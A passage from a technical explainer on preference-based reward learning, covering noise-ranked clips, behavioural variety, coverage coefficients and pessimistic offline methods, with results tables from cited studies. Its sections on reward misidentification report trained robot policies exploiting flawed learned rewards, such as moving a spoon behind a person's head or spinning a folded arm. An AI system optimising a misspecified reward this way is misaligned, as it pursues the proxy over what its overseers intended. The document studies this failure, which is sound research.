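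The cuts from a series of noise levels are not random either. The fast, leaning robot had features (4, 2) for speed and uprightness. If noise reduces both in proportion, a clip at noise level ε has features (1 − ε) · (4, 2), and the difference between any two levels is a multiple of (4, 2). All 190 pairings of the 20 levels therefore make the same cut, which leaves half of the possible weights. These include a weight of 1 on speed and −1 on uprightness, which would reward the robot for leaning.

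Real runs vary, so the differences between them point in slightly different directions. If those directions spread over 20°, the labels still allow 160° of the full 360° of possible reward directions, or 44%. Getting down to 1% would take a spread of 176.4°, which requires pairs where almost opposite changes in the features are both improvements. Pairs that always compare a less noisy clip with a noisier one are unlikely to include such changes. They also leave out comparisons between equally good clips that differ in style, which are the most useful for learning how to trade one feature against another.

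Brown, Goo and Niekum accept that nobody can sample random cuts in practice and present noise as a substitute that still produces varied rankings. The formula therefore doesn't predict how many labels D-REX needs. They also prove a weaker result that doesn't depend on random cuts. A complete ranking of policies never leaves more possible rewards than knowing only which policy is best, because the ranking also identifies the best policy.

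### When more noise is not worse

The labels in D-REX are only right if return falls as noise rises. The supporting theory starts by counting mistakes. Let β be the probability that the clone takes the best action. If there are many actions to choose from, a run of T steps contains on average

T · (1 − β(1 − ε))

suboptimal actions. With β = 0.8 and 1,000 steps, that is 200 mistakes without noise, 600 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1.

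This calculation treats the states in a run as independent and doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. A further result gives an upper bound on how far the noisy clone can fall behind an expert. The bound rises with noise, but that doesn't prove that the clone performs worse. The experiments provide better evidence, since average return fell almost steadily as noise increased on both robots and all seven games.

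The rule that less noise means better play can fail at the lowest noise levels. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to launch a new ball after losing one. A clone without noise may never press it, which stalls the game. Breakout has four actions, so at ε = 0.02 the agent presses the button by accident about once in 200 steps, which is enough to restart play. The slightly noisy agent can then outscore the noiseless one, and a label that prefers the noiseless agent would be wrong. Brown, Goo and Niekum found that most of the Atari games needed some noise for similar reasons, so the lowest level they used for those games was 0.02 rather than 0.

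*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) objects that in more complex domains, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. The paper did not test this or run D-REX, so it remains a conjecture, though the Breakout problem suggests it is a reasonable one.

Pan and colleagues raise another objection that seems more serious for anyone choosing clips, although they aimed it at a different method. Imperfect demonstrators usually struggle with particular skills rather than acting randomly overall. Random noise will rarely reproduce a consistent bad habit, such as a robot's always gripping an object too hard, so the labels may carry little information about how bad that habit is. For their own experiments, Pan and colleagues took the poor behaviour from an early checkpoint.

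### Noise compared with checkpoints

Tien, He and colleagues report one direct comparison in an appendix to *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They usually trained an expert on the true reward and ran it at noise levels of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They labelled the pairs by true return, not by noise level, which avoids the backwards labels that D-REX can produce.

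In one study, clips made with noise did as well as clips from checkpoints, or better. The evidence is a single plot for one task, Reacher, in which a simulated two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the same study, reward models fitted to noise-made clips produced poor policies on Reacher, so both kinds of clip may work poorly for this task.

That is too little evidence to settle which source gives better reward models. Practical differences may matter more. Adding noise requires only one competent policy, or a clone of a demonstrator, and can produce any number of quality levels. Using checkpoints requires a training run saved at the right moments, but the clips show the kinds of mistakes a learning policy really makes.

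### Switching policies within an episode

A trained policy can often correct one random action on the next step, so the agent tends to stay near its usual path under light noise. Switching gives the random policy control for several steps in a row, so the agent can drift somewhere unusual, and the trained policy then has to act from there.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPIC, a measure of how far a learned reward is from the true one. EPIC runs from 0 to 1 and ignores differences that leave the best behaviour unchanged, such as a change of scale. The result depends on the coverage distribution, the collection of moves between states on which the two rewards are compared. Gleave and colleagues tried coverage distributions from random behaviour, expert behaviour, and a mixture that Tien and colleagues describe as switching between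 the two policies.

The test task was a maze with a wall between the agent and the goal. One of the reward functions, Mirage, is misleading because it gives more reward near one "mirage" state than at the goal. It matches the true reward everywhere else. The mirage state is on the far side of the wall, away from the route to the goal.

| Behaviour used for the comparison | EPIC distance from Mirage to the true reward |
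|---|---|
| Random | 0.017 |
| Expert | 0.00005 |
| Mixture | 0.397 |

Mirage looks almost perfect on random or expert behaviour alone, but a policy trained on it got an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for a policy trained on the true reward. Random behaviour rarely gets around the wall, and the expert gets around it but goes straight to the goal. The mixture often gets around the wall and then strays. A pool of separate random and expert clips would not have the same effect, since neither kind visits the mirage state often.

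Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to defeat measures like theirs, so results on it exaggerate the benefit. For the four reward models they learned from data, including one fitted to comparisons, the distance changed by less than a factor of two across the three kinds of behaviour, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. They recommend covering a broad range of plausible moves but not sampling impossible ones, such as teleporting.

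The imitation library offers switching as an option. Three settings of its AgentTrainer class control it:

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| exploration_frac | 0.0 | Share of the sampled behaviour that comes from partly random episodes |
| switch_prob | 0.5 | Chance, at each step of such an episode, of choosing again which policy acts |
| random_prob | 0.5 | Chance that the choice falls on the random policy |

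The default value of exploration_frac is 0.0, so the library produces no partly random episodes. A separate setting controls the 10% of comparisons that it takes from an untrained agent at the start. If a user raises exploration_frac, the library fills the rest of the sample with the most recent episodes of the policy in training.

The new choice can be the policy that is already acting, so at the default values the acting policy changes with probability 0.25 per step. Each policy therefore acts for four steps at a time on average, which may be too short for a robot to get anywhere new. Lowering switch_prob to 0.05 raises the average to 40 steps. Raising it to 1 gives the step-by-step noise of D-REX, with random_prob as ε.

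The library's RandomFragmenter class draws the two clips of a pair independently, so when exploration_frac is 0.2, about a third of pairs contain one clip from the policy being trained and one partly random clip. All the partly random episodes from one AgentTrainer share the same random_prob, so they add only one intermediate skill level. A user who wants a graded series like the one in D-REX has to collect episodes at several values of random_prob.

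## Behavioural variety and what random clips leave out

Behavioural variety is how many different situations and ways of acting a set of clips contains, regardless of their returns. A series of clips made with noise can have a wide quality spread, from bad to good, but little behavioural variety because the clips all show the same way of doing the task.

Suppose the one-legged robot earns one point for every metre it moves to the right. In one pool of clips it hops, crawls, somersaults or slides on its back, and covers one metre each time. Every return is 1, so the quality spread is zero, but the variety is high. In another pool the robot always hops the same way, and increasing noise cuts its distance from four metres to none. The returns vary widely, but the clips show a single behaviour done well or badly.

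A scripted labeller would call every pair in the first pool a tie. Those ties would push the reward model towards giving all four ways of moving the same total reward, but they wouldn't show whether going further is better. Labels on the second pool would show that longer hops are better, but not whether distance or the height of the hop matters, since noise reduces both together. The second pool would also have no labels on crawling.

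### Why random actions show so little

Random actions mostly cancel out. An agent that steps left or right with equal probability is typically about √n steps from its start after n actions. After 1,000 actions, that is about 32 steps, whereas an agent that kept moving in one direction would be 1,000 steps away. Similarly, a robot that sends random commands to its joints tends to twitch near its starting pose.

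Tasks with several stages are harder still. If getting past an obstacle took ten particular actions in a row, and the agent picked each one at random from the 18 that Ibarz and colleagues allowed in their Atari games, it would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Real games are easier, since many different sequences will work, but difficulty still rises very quickly with the length of the task. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the time needed to explore by random actions alone grows exponentially with the size of the environment.

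The resulting clips are hard to rank. Lee and colleagues point out in *PEBBLE* that an agent with a random policy reaches few states and does nothing coherent, so a labeller who wants it to walk has to choose between two clips of it twitching. Ibarz and colleagues found that a high proportion of pairs were ties in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare.

Training the policy doesn't automatically give the labeller more varied clips. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) describes a "policy bias" in the usual training loop. Each new policy is a small update of the previous one, so its behaviour stays close to what the labeller has already seen.

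### Demonstrations as a way into the later stages

Ibarz and colleagues tried to overcome poor exploration by having an expert show the agent where to go. They chose nine Atari games, including three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) that are very hard to explore without help. A professional game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each game.

The policy first learned to imitate these recordings. The labeller then compared 500 pairs of clips from the imitating policy, and another 6,300 pairs over the next 50 million steps of training. In this basic version, nobody labelled the demonstrations, so they affected the reward model only by changing what the agent did and therefore which clips the labeller saw.

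The team also tested automatic labels. A program matched each of the 1,000 clips in the initial 500 pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and labelled the demonstration as better. This added 1,000 labels without any work for the labeller and put later stages of the game into the reward model's training data from the start.

The table compares preferences alone with the version that used both demonstrations and automatic labels. Both columns of agent scores use the full schedule of 6,800 labels from a scripted labeller.

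| Game | Demonstrator's average | Preferences alone | With demonstrations and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
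| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, no number of labels helped an agent without demonstrations, presumably because it never did anything worth preferring. In Hero, extra labels also helped only when the agent had demonstrations. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outperformed one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

Using just 20% of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and using half worked about as well as using all of them. The five Montezuma's Revenge episodes last about 20 minutes in total, whereas 6,800 labels take about nine hours at the 750 per hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed.

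The demonstrations did not help in the three games where preferences alone had already produced a better player than the demonstrator. In Enduro they made performance worse, probably because the training algorithm kept pulling the policy towards the demonstrator's actions throughout the run, rather than because of bad labels. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed that pull, Enduro scores rose, but scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell.

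The automatic labels improved results in the three games that are hard to explore, made no significant difference in most others, and hurt performance in Breakout. They were essential in Private Eye, because ordinary preference labels made the agent much worse than pure imitation. In Breakout, good players dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and clears many bricks. The demonstrator never did this, but the automatic labels still favoured the demonstrator's play. A reward model fitted to them may therefore give higher reward to play that looks like the demonstrator's than to better play.

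Labellers may not be able to guide exploration reliably by preferring clips in which the agent heads somewhere new. Ibarz and colleagues report that the human labellers in their study favoured such clips, and that this created "reward pits", places where the agent got stuck repeating something useless because the reward model scored it highly.

### Exploring before anyone labels

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task, and nobody can easily demonstrate a gait for a four-legged robot. PEBBLE replaces demonstrations with a period of exploration before labelling starts, during which the agent is rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar states.

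The aim is to raise the state entropy, the average of −log p(s) over the states the agent visits, where p(s) is the fraction of its time it spends in state s. An agent that splits its time evenly between m states has an entropy of log m, which is 0 for one state, 2.3 for ten and 4.6 for a hundred.

Robot states are continuous, so a program can't simply count visits. Lee and colleagues estimate p(s) from how crowded the surroundings of s are.

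1. Take all N states stored so far and find the distance r from s to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. A ball of radius r around s then contains k of the N states. In d dimensions its volume is c · rᵈ, where c is a constant.
3. The density at s is therefore roughly k / (N · c · rᵈ).
4. Taking the negative logarithm gives d · log r plus a term that is the same for every state.

The exploration reward is log r, where r is the distance from a state to its k-th nearest neighbour, because only this term depends on the state. A state at distance 0.1 gets a reward of −2.3, one at distance 1 gets 0, and one at distance 10 gets 2.3. The program also divides the reward by a running standard deviation to keep its scale steady. As the agent visits more of a region, the distances there shrink and the reward falls, which pushes the agent to explore elsewhere.

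In the experiments, this phase lasted 10,000 steps. It used environment time but no labels, and Lee and colleagues counted its steps in their learning curves.

Lee and colleagues tested how much exploration contributes to PEBBLE on Quadruped-walk, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. They used 1,400 labels from a scripted labeller and ten runs per version. PEBBLE also recalculates the reward of all stored experience whenever the reward model changes, and this alone improved performance considerably. Adding the exploration phase made learning even faster and raised the final return. They conclude that showing the labeller diverse behaviour leads to a better reward.

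The ablation can't establish on its own that more informative labels explain the gain. PEBBLE's policy also learns directly from the stored exploration, so part of the gain could come from a better-prepared policy. The team's version of the 2017 method is a somewhat better test because it doesn't reuse old experience. Exploration improved its results on Quadruped-walk and on a two-legged walking task, but this version also started from a policy that had already learned to move.

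Exploration can also slow the start of training. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used the same exploration reward for a simulated running robot with two scripted labellers, one favouring speed and the other low energy use. Without the exploration phase, the agent learned faster at first but ended with lower returns.

Mu and colleagues object in *S-EPOA* that an agent can visit many states without doing anything recognisable. An agent that wanders everywhere has a high state entropy, but each one-second clip of it may just show more wandering. They instead train the agent to perform a set of distinct skills before labelling begins. The policy receives a code z along with the state, and its reward is

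log q(s|z) − log p(s)

where q(s|z) is a learned estimate of how likely state s is under skill z. The reward is high in states that are typical of the current skill but rare overall, so different codes come to produce visibly different behaviour.

S-EPOA outperformed PEBBLE on most walking and running tasks when the scripted labeller answered at random on close pairs. But S-EPOA also chose pairs of skills with different predicted returns, so its advantage doesn't come from variety alone.

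### Keeping several policies in play

Exploration at the start does nothing to stop a single policy from narrowing later. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, therefore train three policies at once, all on the same reward model. One, the anchor, only maximises the predicted reward. The other two also receive a bonus for being recognisable:

reward = predicted reward + λ · log q(i|s)

Here q(i|s) is the probability that a separate network, given only state s, assigns to the correct policy i. If three policies are indistinguishable, q(i|s) is 1/3 and its logarithm is −1.1. The logarithm rises to 0 when q(i|s) is 1. A policy receives the bonus only while its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's.

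After each round of labels, a program copies the anchor's networks into the other two policies and turns the bonus off, typically for 5,000 steps. This lets all three adjust to the new reward model before they spread out again.

PB²'s clearest gain came with an imperfect labeller. On a two-legged walking task with 100 labels, the scripted labeller answered at random whenever two returns were within 10% of each other. PB² reached a return of about 750, compared with about 350 for PEBBLE and about 400 for QPA, which draws its pairs from the recent behaviour of a single policy. With a perfect labeller, PB² and QPA did about equally well.

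The results for very small numbers of labels are mixed. The table gives average returns over five runs on two navigation tasks.

| Task | Labels | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 |
| Open arena | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 |

PB² did best in the arena with four labels but not with ten, and in the maze with 20 labels but not with eight. Returns also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 165 for QPA in the top row.

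One maze run illustrates how variety can help. After four labels, the reward models of both PB² and QPA wrongly favoured the upper left of the maze. QPA's single policy kept going there, so its labels were still comparisons between visits to the upper left. By 12 labels, one of the three PB² policies had found a better route. Comparisons between that route and the other policies' behaviour corrected the reward model, and by 16 labels all three policies were taking that route.

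Training several policies isn't enough without the bonus. Driss and colleagues also tried giving each policy its own reward model, fitted to the same labels. The reward models were nearly identical, and on the walking and running tasks the method performed much like QPA.

Kadokawa and colleagues go further and train a new policy from scratch after every update of the reward model, then compare its clips with those of earlier policies. On their four-legged robot, each policy trained for about 4.9 million simulated steps, and the labeller answered only ten questions before the next policy began training. This much training is practical only in a fast simulator.

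They also warn that different behaviours aren't necessarily easy to rank. A labeller may see that one robot trots and another bounds, and still have no preference. They therefore train a second network to predict which policies a person could rank against each other, and reward each new policy both for its predicted quality and for being easy to rank.

### Different routes or different situations

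Behavioural variety includes both the situations in the clips and what the agent does in them. *EnQuery* (de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz, 2024) varies only the agent's behaviour within each pair. A robot drives to a goal past obstacles and a standing person. Four policies share this task, and a term in the training loss pushes their actions apart, less strongly as the robot nears the goal. The labeller compares two complete routes through the same scene. In the standard method used as a baseline, a single policy drives through many random scenes, and the labeller sees four-second excerpts, usually from different scenes.

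A scripted labeller preferred routes that stayed further from the person. With fewer than 18 labels, the four-policy method gave the more accurate reward model. From 18 labels on, the standard method did. The trained robots followed a similar pattern, with the closest approach to the person averaging as follows:

| Labels | Four policies, same scene | One policy, random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.2 m | 2.5 m |
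| 60 | 2.1 m | 2.7 m |

Before any labels, the figure was 1.2 m. The reversal probably happened because two routes through one scene isolate what the labeller cares about, which matters most when labels are few, while random scenes eventually supply a wider range of situations. But that doesn't explain why the four-policy robot got worse with more labels. The two methods also differed in clip length, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

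### When variety wastes labels

Most differences in behaviour have nothing to do with the task. A robot arm that should be turning a lock can explore every corner of its workspace, but a labeller who compares clips of it waving in two of those corners gives the reward model no information about turning the lock.

Several results support this objection. In PB², a bonus weight λ between 0.1 and 0.25 worked best on the two-legged walking task, and a weight of 1 did worse. In EnQuery, the share of successful drives fell rapidly once the term that makes the policies differ passed a certain strength. Ibarz and colleagues also asked for labels on pairs in which both clips were demonstrations, to cover more of the game, but this made no difference to performance.

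Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, respond by rewarding exploration only where it seems relevant. For each position of the robot's hand, a program estimates the density of the preference data there, which Ni and colleagues treat as a sign that people favour the place, and the density of the robot's own visits. The exploration bonus is the first density divided by the second, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and it fades as training goes on. Before rescaling, a position with a density of 10 in the preference data and 1 in the robot's experience has a ratio of 10, while one with the densities reversed has a ratio of 0.1.

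SENIOR also chooses pairs in which the hand clearly moves, and in different directions, so that the labeller has something to compare. Ni and colleagues added both parts of SENIOR to two existing methods, PEBBLE and MRN. MRN also adjusts the reward model according to how well the policy's value estimates work. They tested the combinations on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with 250 to 1,000 scripted labels per task.

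| Method | Average success without SENIOR | With SENIOR |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 53% | 86% |
| MRN | 54% | 97% |

The best competing method reached 70%. Every method in the comparison began with PEBBLE's exploration phase, so these gains were in addition to any from that phase. Each of SENIOR's two parts improved on MRN by itself, and the two together did best. The policies also transferred to a real arm, which opened a box in 90% of 20 attempts, compared with at most 55% for the other methods.

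Ni and colleagues mapped where the arm went during training on the door-lock task. With SENIOR's bonus, its movements were concentrated around the lock by 200,000 steps. RUNE instead rewards the agent for reaching states where several reward models disagree, and they can disagree about irrelevant places as easily as relevant ones. With RUNE, the arm's movements showed no particular concentration around the lock.

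*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the two considerations in a planner that scores each possible course of action by its predicted reward plus the uncertainty about that reward, what the environment will do next, and the longer-term value. It sends pairs to the labeller when their predicted reward and the uncertainty about that reward are both high.

These restrictions also have a drawback, because they depend on the preferences already collected. SENIOR's bonus is close to zero in states that don't appear in any clip in the preference data. PB²'s 90% rule evaluates policies with a reward model that may be wrong, as it was in the maze. If the agent has never been near the lock, neither method will lead it there, so it first needs some unguided exploration or a demonstration.

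That early exploration can be brief. On the walking and running tasks, it took up 9,000 of PB²'s 500,000 steps. It uses labels only if someone then judges the clips, and the usual alternative at that stage is to judge random ones.

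## Coverage and the reward functions that clips cannot tell apart

Coverage is how well the labelled clips determine the reward for the behaviour that a later policy will produce. Even varied clips that differ widely in quality can give poor coverage if two features of behaviour rise and fall together in every pair people compare. Several reward functions then fit the labels equally well, and some would train a policy to do the wrong thing.

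When the reward is a weighted sum of a clip's features, w · φ, the labeller's choice depends on the weights w only through w · d, where d is again the difference in features between the two clips. If two sets of weights give the same w · d for every labelled pair, we cannot distinguish them by collecting more labels on those pairs.

### Different rewards, identical predictions

Suppose the one-legged robot's clips have two features, forward speed and knee bending, and the labeller cares only about speed, so the true weights are (1, 0). All the clips show the same hopping policy with varying amounts of noise, and since the robot bends its knee to hop, the two features rise together. The two clips in each pair differ by (2, 2).

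The table compares three sets of weights on one of these pairs and on a new pair. In the new pair, the robot squats on the spot in one clip, with features (0, 4), and hops in the other, with features (2, 2).

| Weights on speed and bending | Probability of choosing the better hop | Probability of choosing the squat over the hop |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (0, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (½, ½) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

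On the hopping pairs, all three predict a difference of 2, so they have the same loss on the training labels and the same accuracy on any held-out pairs from the same source. The weights (−1, 2) also predict a difference of 2, although they penalise moving forward. A policy trained on (0, 1) would learn to bend the robot's knee as much as possible, whether or not that moved the robot forward.

A wider quality spread doesn't help distinguish these weights. If more noise made the clips in each pair differ by (6, 6), the true gap would grow from 2 to 6, and all of the weights would predict the better hop with the same probability, 0.9975.

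Comparing the squatting clip with the hop separates the reward functions, and the true gap between the two clips is only 2, the same as in the original pairs. One label isn't conclusive, because a labeller who follows the formula still picks the squat 12% of the time. On average, it takes about two labels to make the answers 20 times as probable under the true weights as under (0, 1), and about nine to reach the same ratio against (½, ½).

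### Measuring coverage for a particular policy

To summarise which differences occur in n labelled pairs, take the average of ddᵀ:

Σ = (1/n)(d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + … + dₙdₙᵀ)

Σ is the information matrix without the factor P(1 − P). If u is a change in the weights, then uᵀΣu is the average squared change in the predicted difference over the labelled pairs. For the hopping pairs and u = (−1, 1), this average is zero.

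What matters for a policy is how much the same change alters its predicted reward. Let v be the average features of the policy's clips minus the average features of some reference behaviour. The predicted advantage of the policy over the reference then changes by u · v, and the coverage coefficient is

C = max over u of (u · v) / √(uᵀΣu) = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

C measures how wrong the reward model could be about the policy per unit of typical error on the labelled pairs. A low value means good coverage. The second form requires Σ to be invertible. If some change in the weights affects the policy's reward but none of the labelled pairs, C is infinite.

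The linear coefficient comes from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) defines a similar ratio for other reward models, including neural networks, directly from the errors in predicted reward differences.

The reference is there because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both actions, so comparisons can't determine its weight, and without a reference C would be infinite for the first action. But that weight can't affect which action is better. Subtracting the reference (1, 0) from both feature vectors removes the first feature, and C becomes 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest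 using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

For the robot, the reference is lying still, with features (0, 0). One policy hops, with average features (4, 4), and another squats on the spot, with average features (0, 4). The table shows how C changes for each policy as the share of hop–squat pairs increases. The clips in each of these pairs differ in features by (−2, 2).

| Share of hop–squat pairs | C for the hopping policy | C for the squatting policy |
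|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | infinite |
| 10% | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.0 |

With no hop–squat pairs, the labels cover the hopping policy but not the squatting one. Replacing a tenth of the labelled pairs with hop–squat pairs makes the coverage coefficient finite for squatting and barely raises it for hopping. Replacing half improves coverage of squatting further but leaves fewer labels relevant to the hopping policy.

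Coverage therefore depends on a policy that doesn't exist yet when people label the clips. Which policy emerges depends on the reward model's errors. If the fit happens to give weights of (0, 1), training produces the squatting policy, which the labels didn't cover.

A reward model may also work for one policy but fail for another. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* points out that most research tests a reward model only on the policy trained alongside it. In its experiments, some reward models failed when used to train a new policy from scratch, and how badly they failed could depend on the make-up of the trajectory dataset.

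### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Reward misidentification occurs when a reward model predicts held-out comparisons well, but a policy trained on its reward behaves badly. Tien and colleagues studied it on three simulated tasks: Reacher, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

For each task, they recorded 324 whole runs of an expert policy at six noise levels, rather than clips of a second or two, and labelled all 52,326 possible pairs by true return. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs. They then trained policies on the learned reward and, for comparison, on the true reward, for a million steps with three repetitions each.

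| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

To check whether the training algorithm was at fault, Tien and colleagues also used each learned reward to score the policies trained on the true reward. On every task, those successful policies scored lower than the failing ones. In Feeding, the predicted return was 277 for the failing policy and 124 for the successful one. The algorithm had therefore found behaviour that the reward model scored highly, and the fault lay in the reward model.

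The feeding robot learned to move the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, and few if any went behind the head. Suppose the mouth is at position 0 and the spoon starts at −30 cm. Moving from −20 to −10 brings the spoon closer and also increases its signed position, so a reward for either one explains the labels. Moving from 0 to +10 takes the spoon away from the mouth but still increases its signed position, which is what the reward model had learned to use.

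More labels of the same kind gave uneven results. When the number of labels increased from 780 to 52,326, the success rate rose from 0.057 to 0.603 in Feeding but only from zero to 0.013 in itch scratching. In Reacher, the success rate rose from 0.040 to 0.100 while the true return fell from −13 to −43, compared with −5.6 for the policy trained on the true reward.

The same team found less of a problem with a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With 780 labels, the reward model was misidentified. With 52,326 labels, it correctly scored the expert above the policy trained on it, and the policy probably performed poorly because the training algorithm failed.

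### Features that should not matter

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance from the fingertip to the target and on the size of the action. The reward model also received the joint angles and their speeds, which Tien and colleagues call distractor features. In the training runs, reward was slightly higher when the joints moved faster, and the reward model gave joint speed a small positive weight.

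That small weight had little effect on the order of the recorded runs. But the robot can spin its arm far faster than it did in any of those runs, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it. In terms of the coverage coefficient, the policy made v very long in a direction where the pairs hardly varied. On the test pairs, the same reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach.

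Removing all the distractors greatly improved performance on Reacher, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing them brought no such improvement in Feeding, because the reward model there had misused a relevant feature, the difference in position between spoon and mouth. That feature belongs in the true reward, so no list of irrelevant inputs would have included it.

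The itch-scratching task suggests that reward models can fail for reasons besides poor coverage. A proper scratch requires contact near the itch, movement since the last contact, and limited force. The reward model's input included all the measurements needed to identify one, but the model failed even with more labels, a larger network and no distractors. Performance improved greatly only when the input included a ready-made indicator of whether the robot had just scratched. Better clips might not have been enough for a network that didn't learn to combine those measurements.

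Tien and colleagues also used the EPIC distance introduced earlier to measure how far some reward models were from the true reward. They measured it once on behaviour like that in the labelled runs and once on the behaviour of the policies trained afterwards.

| Reward model | Distance on behaviour like the labelled runs | Distance on the later policy's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
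| Labels with random errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

In both comparisons, the reward model that looks better on the labelled behaviour is worse on the behaviour that matters. A researcher who chose between them by held-out accuracy could easily pick the worse one. Across the team's experiments, validation accuracy was not strongly related to policy performance, and the policy trained with one reward model of 0.995 accuracy was worse than the policy trained with another of 0.985.

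An obvious remedy is to label the new policy's behaviour, as in online collection. In a preliminary test, the team recorded ten runs from the latest policy, labelled every pair that included at least one of them, and updated the reward model and the policy. After 50 such rounds, test error was very low but the policies were still poor. This is surprising, because the new pairs could compare a spinning arm with a successful reach, a comparison the original data lacked. The new labels may have had too little influence, since each update made only ten passes over a growing dataset that still contained all the old pairs. A different schedule might still work.

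### What the theorems guarantee

Zhu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues study offline learning, where the recordings and labels are fixed in advance. Both prove that a method can compete with any target policy that the labelled pairs cover, even if the pairs cover other policies badly. The method has to be pessimistic:

1. Fit the reward model to the labels.
2. Keep every reward function that fits almost as well as the best one.
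3. Score each policy by its advantage over the reference behaviour under the least favourable of those reward functions.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

With labels only on hopping pairs, every weight vector that still fits the labels has weights that sum to about 1. The hopping policy has features (4, 4), so its advantage is about 4 under all of them. The squatting policy's advantage is four times the weight on bending, which could be anything, so its worst case is low and the method rejects it. But the method would also reject a robot that shuffles quickly on a straight leg, with features (6, 0) and a true return of 6. Pessimism avoids behaviour with uncertain reward, but it provides no way to find out whether some of that behaviour is better.

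For linear rewards, the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues has roughly this form:

shortfall ≤ c · C · √((m + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

The shortfall is the target policy's true return minus the chosen policy's true return. In the bound, m is the number of features, n is the number of labels, and c is a constant. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. If the coverage coefficient doubles, the same guarantee requires four times as many labels.

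The remaining term, γ, is the smallest value of P(1 − P) under any allowed reward. It is 0.076 if the largest possible gap is 2.4 and 0.0025 if that gap is 6, so the same guarantee takes about 950 times as many labels with the larger gap. This is a worst-case bound, so the loss with real labels should be smaller, but a wide quality spread does not by itself improve the bound.

The proofs assume that labellers' choices follow a known formula such as Bradley–Terry, that rewards are bounded, and that the true reward is among the functions the reward model can represent. The basic versions also assume that the learner knows how the environment responds to actions. Zhan and colleagues drop this last assumption, but the recordings then also have to cover the environment's responses to the target policy's actions.

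Neural networks fit these conditions less well. Zhu and colleagues also bound the error of some nonlinear reward models, but part of that bound doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. The third and fourth steps are also hard to compute in general. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the theory of the offline setting as relatively limited, and says that being cautious enough about uncertain rewards is a primary challenge.

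### What happens without pessimism

Most practical systems train a policy on the best-fitting reward model. Zhu and colleagues use an example with four actions to show how this can fail.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

One label compares actions 2 and 3, and all the others compare actions 1 and 2. With probability 0.27, the labeller picks the worse action in the comparison of 2 and 3. The fit then gives the first feature a positive weight, and the policy chooses action 1 or 2 even though action 4 is best, so it scores at least one point less than it could. More labels on actions 1 and 2 never correct this, because those actions have the same value of the first feature.

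The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 no matter how many labels (n) there are, whereas the pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In simulations with 10 to 500 labels, the ordinary fit's average error on the labelled comparisons shrank as expected, but its policy didn't improve.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about how a reward model's expected error on the data relates to the regret of a policy trained with that model, which is how far the policy falls short of the best one. If every possible behaviour has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But how small it has to be depends on the data, and for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. Similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy close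 to a starting policy.

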